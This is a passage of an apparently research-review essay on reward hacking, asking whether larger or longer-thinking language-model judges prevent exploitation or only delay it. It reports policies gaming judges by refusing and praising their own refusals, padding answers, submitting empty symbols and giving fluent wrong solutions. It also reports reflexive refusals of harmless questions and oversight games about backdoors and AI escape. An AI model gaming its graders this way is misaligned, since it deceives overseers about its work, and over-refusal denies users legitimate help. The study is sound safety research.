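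The outcome is much worse when very large errors are less rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze judges whose error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that some policy then earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, so its true quality is no better.

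A policy can raise its average score by g if, on a fraction g/t of prompts, it gives an answer that the judge overrates by t. If such answers make up a fraction q of the starting policy's output, this uses at most about (g/t) × log(1/q) nats. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, log(1/q) is roughly t²/2, so the bound is about gt/2, which grows with t. If q falls only as a power of t, log(1/q) grows only as fast as log t, so the bound shrinks toward zero as t rises.

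Suppose one answer in a million is overrated by 10,000 points. A policy that gives such an answer 1 percent of the time raises its average score by 100 and uses about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If one answer in a billion is overrated by a million points, a policy that gives it 0.1 percent of the time raises its average score by 1,000 and uses only 0.013 nats. A KL penalty can't stop this because it penalizes the more extreme exploit less.

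Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold reward as proxy reward rose. Independent normal noise would have let gold reward keep rising, so the fall must come mostly from other errors, such as a judge that learned to favor long answers and still favors them when they are far too long.

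Kwa and his co-authors examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail real judges have. On 16,000 answers written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. They then ran an automated search for texts that it would score highest. The best text was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about extreme gibberish, but the search looked only for high scores, so it may have missed fluent answers with a smaller error and a far higher probability, such as the empty openers that Zhao and colleagues found.

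A judge with a limited range of scores, such as 0 to 9 or pass and fail, has no heavy tail, and Kwa and his co-authors note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Such a judge can still have blind spots. If a fraction e of the starting policy's answers exploit a blind spot, training the policy to exploit it in every answer takes log(1/e) nats of KL divergence, a finite amount that long training can reach.

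### Growth laws for the judge budget

In the search calculation that opens the case against fixed judges, the chance of at least one false acceptance depends almost entirely on the product en when e is small. To keep that chance constant as n grows, the judge's error rate e must fall as 1/n, which means log(1/e), measured in nats, must rise as fast as log n.

The compute this takes depends on how e changes with c, the judge's budget per answer. If e falls as a power of c, so that e = A/c^a, the budget must grow polynomially, as n^(1/a). If each additional amount h of budget halves e, the budget must grow logarithmically, as h × log₂(n). If e never falls below some floor f, no budget is enough once n is well above 1/f.

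These cases lead to very different bills. Take again a run that spends one unit of compute on judging for every nine on producing an answer and learning from it, and let the number of rollouts rise a thousandfold:

| How the error rate falls with the budget c | Budget per answer afterwards | Judging's share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with each added unit | 11 units | 55% |
| As 1/c² | 32 units | 78% |
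| As 1/c | 1,000 units | 99% |
| As 1/√c | 1,000,000 units | over 99.99% |
| Stops at a floor | No budget is enough in the long run | – |

Freivalds' check behaves like the top row, since ten more rounds offset a thousand times as much search. A language-model judge that votes several times may behave this way only for the first few votes. Suppose a judge always accepts one in 10,000 wrong answers and accepts each of the others with 10 percent probability, independently on each vote. If an answer must win every vote, the error rate is about 0.1 with one vote, 0.01 with two, 0.001 with three and 0.0002 with four. A fifth vote lowers it to 0.00011, and further votes do almost nothing because nearly all the remaining errors are ones the judge makes every time.

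The 1/n rule is too strict because a single lucky acceptance rarely does harm. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern took over until it had collected more than 200 rewards. On that evidence, a run is safe as long as the most exposed pattern would collect fewer than about 200 rewards, which for a million rollouts allows an exposure of up to about one in 5,000. The limit still falls as 1/n, but it is higher and applies to the most exposed pattern rather than the total error rate. The experiments all used one small policy, so the threshold may differ in other settings.

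In another respect, the rule may be too lenient. It assumes blind search, as in best-of-n, where finding an exploit of probability e takes about 1/e tries. Reinforcement learning can find one in fewer tries when partly successful attempts also earn some reward. Measurements by Gao and colleagues suggest how large the difference might be. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, and all of it went toward the nearest blind spot, log(1/e) would have to grow at the same rate. Even a judge whose error halves with each added unit of compute would then need a compute budget that grows that fast. This is surely too pessimistic, since much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes unrelated to exploits. A judge with a soundness guarantee avoids this problem because it has no blind spot to move toward.

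### The measurement that would decide among them

The growth laws differ only in how the judge's error rate falls as its budget grows, which researchers could measure. They would need a task with a reliable gold reward, such as programs with thorough hidden tests, and a judge that doesn't see those tests. They could then run the same judge at several budgets, for example with 1, 4, 16 and 64 times as many thinking tokens, and record how often it accepts wrong answers.

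The wrong answers have to come from a search against the judge at each budget. Ordinary wrong answers would mostly reveal errors that no policy exploits, and answers found by fooling the lowest-budget version would make the higher-budget versions look better than they are. Grading each answer several times would show how much of the error is random and how much is consistent. If the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line as the budget rises, the logarithmic law holds. If the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget, the polynomial law holds, and the slope is −a. If the curve flattens, the judge's error rate has a floor.

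To show with 95 percent confidence that a judge accepts fewer than one wrong answer in a million, researchers would have to see it reject about three million wrong answers in a row. It may be more practical to train policies against the judge at each budget and record how many rollouts pass before exploitation begins. Under the polynomial law, ten times the budget would multiply that number by 10^a. Under the logarithmic law, equal additions to the budget would multiply it by equal factors. With a floor, it would stop growing however much compute the judge received.

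## Whether larger and longer-thinking judges prevent exploitation or only delay it

Work on best-of-n sampling suggested that a larger judge budget would help. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that judges that write out their reasoning improve with model size and with compute at judging time. But the reported gains come from selecting among answers from a fixed policy. Only training can show whether a policy learns to exploit a better judge, and a few research groups have now trained policies against judges with different budgets.

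### Larger judges that score without reasoning

Liu and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments, using general requests that have no single correct answer. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores, then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 other prompts.

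Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. Increasing judge size eightfold generally delayed exploitation but did not prevent it, and by the end of training every policy was exploiting its judge. Policies trained against larger judges also generally reached a higher gold score before it fell.

The researchers also gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric, a list of criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. This raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, but the policies still exploited it. This is only limited evidence against the view that better information protects a judge. The gold judge wrote the rubrics from the prompt and the scoring rules alone, so they contained nothing about the answers that the smaller judge could not have worked out itself.

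### More thinking tokens

Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges in two stages. They first used distillation, training the judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. They then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the gold judge's. To vary the amount of thinking, they had the gold judge reason at three levels of effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each.

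| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement with the gold judge | What happened to the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | Reached high scores from their judge soonest and exploited it most severely |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Gold scores higher than with the low-effort judge, especially for one of the policies |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | Highest gold scores on average, which kept rising as training went on |

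More thinking helped by this measure, but with diminishing returns: about 23 times as many tokens nearly halved the disagreement with the gold judge, from 20.1 to 10.7. If the errors that policies exploit fell equally slowly, the polynomial law would apply with a ≈ 0.2, and the judge would need about 30 times as much thinking each time the number of rollouts doubled. No developer could sustain that for long. However, the disagreement figures come from ordinary answers, so they are a weak guide to how often a judge accepts the answers that a policy finds by searching.

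Reasoning by itself did not prevent exploitation. Policies exploited a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters less severely than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the gold score still fell. When reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without distillation, policies exploited them much as they had exploited the judges that did not reason.

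Agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain which judges were exploited. The 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation reached 86.0 agreement and the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge reached 85.9, yet gold scores collapsed with the first and climbed with the second. Policies also exploited the 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason, although its agreement was higher than either (87.8). Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning during its own training. Another possible explanation involves how the policies earned their high gold scores.

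### A policy that fools the gold judge

As the first section described, one of these policies learned to refuse the task and praise its own refusal. With the distilled judges, gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy after enough exploration. They read more than 100 outputs from one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and it used the refusal trick consistently. The gold judge's instructions already told it to mark down answers crafted to win a high score. They rewrote those instructions several times to target this trick, but the gold judge still missed it.

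The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent. On a set of harder technical questions with a different baseline, the policy scored only 39.1 percent. Policies trained from the other two starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

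In another experiment, the judge compared a policy's answers in pairs, which made training take about six times as long. The resulting policy scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder questions. It padded its answers with invented requirements that the answers met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own. The judge that used more compute therefore led to an exploit that worked on more kinds of question. Compute may not be the reason, since this judge was also larger and compared answers in pairs, as Arena-Hard does.

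This complicates any comparison that relies on the gold score, which also rises when a policy fools the gold judge. A judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning probably makes some of the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits one is more likely to fool the other. The distilled judges may look better partly for this reason, even if they are no harder to exploit. The same doubt applies to the comparison of effort levels.

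A fall in the gold score is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but a rise is only weak evidence that none is happening. This applies to any study that treats a stronger model's judgments as the truth. Such a study can measure how well a small judge substitutes for a large one, but showing that the answers improved requires a check with different weaknesses, such as hidden tests or human readers. A second language model may not be different enough. The same trick worked on both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and one reason may be that both come from OpenAI.

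### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the reference harder to fool by using three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the share of the total weight the answer earned.

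The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. The weak judge agreed with the majority of the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields but cost considerably more to run. Because the two differ in size, reasoning and training, the comparison shows the effect of a better judge but doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

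The policy was checked every 25 steps for criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject the same four, the rate is 40 percent.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions against the weak judge, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points.

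The rise matters more than the level because the policy writes a new answer at every check, so a judge that erred at random would newly credit some unmet criteria each time, even if the policy had learned nothing. The panel also makes mistakes, so some of the credits it rejected may have been correct. On a measure of agreement with medical and science experts that weighs passes and failures equally, the strong judge scored about 80 out of 100 and the panel members scored between 79 and 81.

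HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, provides a separate check. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 (out of 1) after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

These figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so a developer who stopped the weak-judge run at its peak would have kept roughly 70 percent of the gain achieved with the strong judge. The developer could not have used the weak judge's own score to decide when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

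Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that showed roughly when the panel's score peaked. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. With the weak judges, it stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The measurement needs a rubric but no second judge.

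### Where the rubric is silent

A better judge could not fix flaws in the rubric. On the medical questions, panel models that applied the rubric preferred the answers of the policy trained against the strong judge on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4 percent.

The cause is probably what the criteria reward. About 90 percent of the rubric weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting. Less than 9 percent went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize something unwanted. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind to 42.5 percent, while its rate on the second kind slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Medical answers became almost three times as long with the strong judge and four times as long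 with the weak one. If no criterion covers a false statement, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will not penalize it.

Training with the strong judge still did less damage. The panel also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. For medical answers, training lowered the rating by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. For science answers, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Some of the damage therefore came from the judge's errors, and a larger judge would be unlikely to remove the rest.

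The ratings without a rubric may exaggerate the harm from longer answers. The panel had to score conciseness separately, and the scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of errors would score lower on both. HealthBench, by contrast, probably understates the harm, because about three quarters of its weight rewards answers for what they include.

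Better criteria may help where more compute cannot, though the evidence is mixed. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that rewards based on rubrics designed to distinguish among very good answers substantially reduce overoptimization. But Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from RubricHub, whose creators also describe it as highly discriminative, so rubrics designed to tell answers apart may still reward padding.

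### Judges that have the correct answer

A judge's task is easier when it has an answer key and only has to decide whether two mathematical answers match. Even then, a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a program to check answers first and a language model to recheck those the program rejected. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to do the rechecking. On ordinary answers, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68 to 73 percent, and the share of correct answers that the model accepted rose from 49 to 62 percent.

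After about 450 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter policy, the fine-tuned judge's scores jumped while those of GPT-4o, the gold judge, did not. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. Toward the end of training, GPT-4o's scores fell steeply. The same judge without fine-tuning was less accurate but was not exploited during training. This may have been luck, since it accepted empty symbols as correct on 23.6 percent of test problems, compared with 29.5 percent for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were not strong enough to find this weakness.

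They also tested 13 kinds of trick on judges with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger judges generally accepted fewer of them, but the improvement was uneven. One trick, which they call answer explanation, worked on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models at the following rates:

| Judge size (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 7.6% |
| 14 | 0.0% |
| 32 | 16.6% |
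| 72 | 0.0% |

The judge's training mattered as much as its size. A 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had an average acceptance rate of 12 percent across all the tricks, ten times that of the general-purpose model of the same size.

The judges that best resisted exploitation used very little compute. They had 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and were trained to give a verdict without writing anything first. On the six tricks reported in most detail, neither accepted more than about 1 percent of attempts. When the researchers trained a policy against the 3-billion-parameter judge, that judge's scores stayed within 0.004 of the gold judge's throughout.

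This seems to contradict the experiments with general requests, where judges that did not reason did worst. *Think-RM*, a 2025 paper on reward models, also describes judges that write out their reasoning as more robust than conventional reward models. Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives the policy something to manipulate, because an answer that opens with a confident claim can steer what the judge writes next. The difference between the tasks probably matters too. A judge with an answer key has little to work out, so more thinking mostly gives it more chances to make mistakes, whereas a judge without one has to decide what a good answer would look like, and thinking helps with that.

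Sometimes a small addition to the judge stops exploitation without the need for a larger judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which confused the language-model judge into accepting them. The researchers added one general check on the style of the agent's output, and the exploitation stopped in their follow-up runs.

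### Why short runs cannot separate delay from prevention

In two of these experiments, a better judge seemed to hold up to the end: gpt-oss-120b with rubrics, and the small direct-verdict judge with an answer key. Either might still have failed in a longer run. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 600, their distilled reasoning judges would also have looked successful, because the gold score was rising steadily and the sharp acceleration that led them to look for an exploit had not yet happened.

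The rubric experiment allows a rough estimate of how much longer a run would have to be. The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, both credited criteria that ask for two things when the answer contained only one. But the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many criteria as the strong judge on ordinary medical answers from the starting policy, and about seven times as many over all of training.

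Lyu and colleagues found that the time to exploitation is roughly inversely proportional to how often the policy earns reward from the judge's mistakes. If that also holds for rubrics, the strong judge would last two to seven times as long as the weak one. The policy trained against the weak judge began to lose ground on HealthBench after step 200, so the policy trained against the strong judge would begin to do so somewhere between steps 400 and 1,400. The medical runs ended at about step 475, too early to show whether the strong judge would have failed soon afterwards or never.

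Delay may be enough in practice, since a judge only has to last as long as the planned training. Whether judge compute has to grow then depends on how long each increase in compute delays exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained judges of different sizes, and policies exploited all of them within the run, so the step at which exploitation of each judge began could give a first estimate. But the largest judge was only eight times the size of the smallest, and the onset of exploitation also depends on the policy and on chance. Liu and colleagues describe the delay in general terms and do not fit a growth law to it.

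The case for prevention is strongest when the judge has an answer key. Such a judge only compares the policy's answer with the key, so it has few ways to go wrong, and careful training can remove most of them. The policy would then have to find one of the rare remaining mistakes while correct answers earned far more reward. This argument doesn't apply to general requests, where judges of every size and thinking length have had weaknesses that an 8-billion-parameter policy could find.

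### The missing experiment

Training policies against one judge at several thinking budgets would test the growth laws, but distinguishing delay from prevention would also require training lengths that span several orders of magnitude. Researchers could let the judge think for 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens and train a policy against each version for up to 100,000 steps. If they checked the policy regularly, one long run could replace all the shorter ones, as long as settings such as the learning rate did not depend on the planned length.

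If exploitation began later with each larger thinking budget but still began, more thinking would only delay it. If the judge with the largest budget went all 100,000 steps without being exploited, that would be good evidence that it prevents exploitation in any training run of that length.

The experiments so far suggest that hidden tests would make a better gold reward than a language model, for the reasons seen with the refusing policy. All versions of the judge should have the same training data, because Liu and colleagues showed how much the training method matters. Each combination would also need several runs, since identical setups can collapse with one random seed and not with another. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setup.

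The 1,200-step runs with reasoning judges took about 120 hours each, so 100,000 steps at that speed would take more than a year. Smaller policies and shorter answers would reduce this considerably. Researchers could also measure how often the starting policy produces tricks that the judge accepts at each budget, and use the relation that Lyu and colleagues found to predict when exploitation will begin. They would then need only a few long runs to test the predictions.

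## Whether the judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy sets the pace

The experiments with larger judges mostly kept the policy the same size, but developers also replace their policies with more capable ones. If exploitation depends only on the judge's accuracy, a judge that is good enough for one policy should also be good enough for a stronger one, at least over a run of the same length. If it depends on the judge's lead, or how much more capable the judge is than the policy, the judge has to improve every time the policy does.

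### A model in which the lead matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a model of weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. They had language models play games in which one player, the Guard, tries to catch or stop another, the Houdini. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts who will win. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini E_H, the Guard wins with probability

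1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with general capability, measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They modelled the relation as a line in three pieces. The game rating is flat below some minimum capability, where a model cannot play the game at all. It then rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and is flat after that. In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the ratings roughly followed this shape.

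On the rising piece, let m_G be the slope for Guards and m_H the slope for Houdinis. A Guard with general capability g_G then faces a Houdini with general capability g_H at odds that depend only on

m_G × g_G − m_H × g_H

If the slopes are equal, this comes down to the lead, g_G − g_H. If m_H is zero, only the Guard's own capability matters. So the same model covers both accounts, and in general the overseer has to gain m_H/m_G points for every point the other side gains. Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games:

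| Game | What the Houdini does | Ratings as general capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | Both rise, the Guard's faster |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer in front of a judge | Only the Guard's rises |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a wrong behavior in a working program | Both rise, the Houdini's faster |
| Wargames | Plays an AI that tries to escape its developer | Only the Guard's rises |

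Backdoor Code is the worst case for a judge, because the Guard would have to improve faster than the Houdini to keep up. But stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. The Guards missed working backdoors from strong models no more often than those from weak ones. Backdoor Code is therefore closer than the slopes suggest to a case where only the judge's accuracy matters.

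Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the first overseer. They allowed for a chain in which the first overseer checks a slightly stronger model, that model checks the next, and every check has to succeed. Adding a check makes each one easier but creates another chance to fail. For example, suppose Guard and Houdini ratings both rise one point for each point of general capability, the final model is 500 points ahead in general capability, and its Houdini rating is 300 points above the first overseer's Guard rating. A single check then succeeds 15 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a chain of two checks and 16 percent for a chain of three.

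With the best chain length for each game, the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap was 9.4 percent for Wargames, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code, 13.5 percent for Mafia and 51.7 percent for Debate, where a judge could be right half the time by guessing. These figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, since the 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers prompted the Houdinis to deceive rather than training them to. The ratings measure how well a model can deceive an overseer without feedback from that overseer, so they can't show how quickly a model would find the overseer's mistakes during training.

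### Crossing judges with policies

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the two accounts by training policies against judges. The crossed design paired different policies with different judges so that some pairs had similar leads but different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training to imitate worked solutions, they solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out GSM8K problems. The judges were frozen models from several families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and they answered without reasoning first. The reward was based on how much more probable the judge made "Yes" than "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Each GRPO run lasted 150 to 250 steps of 64 rollouts.

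Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). He also set a pass mark for each judge so that it accepted 80 percent of the starting policy's correct answers. If the judge accepts a share F₀ of wrong answers at the start and a share F later, the fooled fraction is

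(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

The fooled fraction is 0 when the share of wrong answers the judge accepts has not changed, and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge went from accepting 26.5 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers to accepting about 86 percent, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.8.

Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and policy, including these eight:

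| Judge (billions of parameters) | Policy (billions) | Judge AUC at the start | Step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.5 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 1.5 | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.5 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 1.5 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.5 | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 1.5 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
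| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.5 | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 0.5 | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

Wang measured a judge's lead as the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one had a lead of 1.49 over the larger policy. The smaller policy still fooled its judge sooner, reaching a fooled fraction of 0.5 at about step 26, compared with step 90 for the larger policy. If the lead set the pace, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the other.

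The factor of 3.5 probably overstates the difference. The larger judge's fooled fraction levelled off just below 0.5, so when, or whether, a run crossed 0.5 depended on chance. At a threshold of 0.3, the factor was 2.6. A second pair showed the same result more weakly, with the larger lead lasting about half as long at the 0.5 threshold.

In both pairs, the judge with the larger lead faced the weaker policy, which gave fewer correct answers at the start. By a rough calculation from Wang's figures for the first pair, wrong answers initially made up about half of what the judge accepted in the larger-lead combination and about a fifth in the other. This difference alone might make exploitation faster. But both policies took about equally long to exploit the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, although wrong answers made up about 40 percent of what it accepted from the smaller policy and 20 percent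 from the larger one. This favors the judge's accuracy as the explanation.

### How far accuracy explains the results

Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction in steps 101–150 was −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. The interval for the difference between the two correlations also reached zero, so Wang concludes that the data cannot formally separate them. His lead is the judge's log-odds minus a constant for each policy, so the two measures differ only through the policy, and he had just two policies.

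Neither correlation with the time to exploitation was distinguishable from zero. Comparing the two policies against the same judge was also inconclusive. At the 0.3 threshold, the larger policy took about 30 percent longer to exploit the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge but about 10 percent less time to exploit the 7-billion-parameter one, a difference well within the noise.

AUC also failed to explain some differences between model families. A Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters and a Llama judge with 3 billion had nearly the same AUC against the larger policy (0.702 and 0.697), but the policy fooled the Qwen3 judge about twice as fast and to a greater extent. In earlier experiments, policies sometimes exploited the more accurate of two judges. So accuracy explains the results best if it means accuracy on the answers that training finds, which nobody can measure on the starting policy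 alone.

The Qwen3 judge was also the only one smaller than its policy, with less than half the parameters. Wang compared it with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge to see whether it would fail sooner, but the Qwen3 judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at step 18, one step later than the Qwen2.5 judge. This is weak evidence, because the Qwen3 judge solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5 percent against 61), so it was smaller without being clearly weaker. Wang cites work by Kenton and others in which weakening a judge that was already weaker than its policy sped up exploitation, but weakening a judge lowers both its accuracy and its lead over the policy.

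Within each family, larger judges ended up less fooled. For the Qwen2.5 judges, five times as many parameters delayed the 0.3 threshold by a factor of 3.5 with the smaller policy and 2.6 with the larger one. If that trend continued, doubling the length of training would require a judge about 2.4 to 3.2 times as large. This is an extrapolation from three sizes, and most of the delay came from the step from 3 to 7 billion parameters. Still, a judge might have to grow with training length even if it never has to grow with the policy. Size did not reliably predict how fooled a judge would be across families, since the OLMo 2 judge with 7 billion parameters ended up slightly more fooled than the Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion.

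### What the policies learned, and how much to trust the result

The policies in these runs learned to write fluent, wrong solutions. In one example, the larger policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge approved the solution. No combination raised accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, about the size of the measurement error. With the weakest judges, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 33 to 2 percent.

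A flat result could also mean that the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach anything. To check this, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had been the obstacle. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. For that policy, the judge-rewarded runs show how fast a judge's existing errors spread, but not that a better judge would have helped it learn.

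Each combination had only two to four runs, all on grade-school mathematics with small policies and judges that answered with a single word. Judges that reason may behave differently, as Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest. Wang fixed a written specification before each stage but chose some endpoints after seeing earlier results. He discloses that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code, launched the runs, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript, while he proposed the questions, designed the stages and checked the numbers. The same model helped audit the labels, so independent replication would be more valuable than usual.

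Wang summarizes a related result in a different setting, from a 2025 manuscript by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov that a conference rejected. According to his summary, they varied the size of both the policy and the reward model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing and found that the reward model's size mattered most, even when it was far larger than the policy.

### Whether stronger policies exploit the same judge more

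If the lead matters, a stronger policy should exploit an unchanged judge more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found early evidence that this can happen. They trained agents on nine flawed reward formulas across four simulated settings (highway traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game). For each formula, they varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned a lower true reward.

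In four of those cases the drop was sudden, which the researchers call a phase transition. In the traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward measured the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Networks beyond a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp forever. Average speed rose because nobody had to brake, but the average commute grew longer because the stopped car never arrived. Testing only small networks would have given a developer no warning of this change.

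These agents were not language models, and the judges were formulas that left out part of the goal. The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the cases, so a judge's high average accuracy did little to prevent gaming. In the Atari game, though, larger agents rewarded for avoiding shots survived longer and also improved their true score.

Recent work with language models mostly finds the opposite trend. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only whether the policy refused. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. Under this reward, an unsure policy earns more on average by refusing any request with more than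 a one-third chance of being risky. A second reward also compared the answer's wording with that of a reference answer.

A much larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters, then labelled which responses were reward hacking, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question:

| Policy size (billions of parameters) | Hacking rate, refusal-only reward | Hacking rate, with reference answer |
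|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger policies hacked less, but with the refusal-only reward, the hacking rate barely fell between 8 and 32 billion parameters. At the largest size, 54.9 percent of the responses were still worse than those of the model before reinforcement learning. A better reward helped about as much as a larger policy, since the 4-billion-parameter policy with the reference answer hacked less than the 32-billion-parameter policy without it. A third reward added credit for mentioning things that appeared in the image, checked by matching keywords. It raised the hacking rate at every size because the policy could pass the added check by mentioning the right words.

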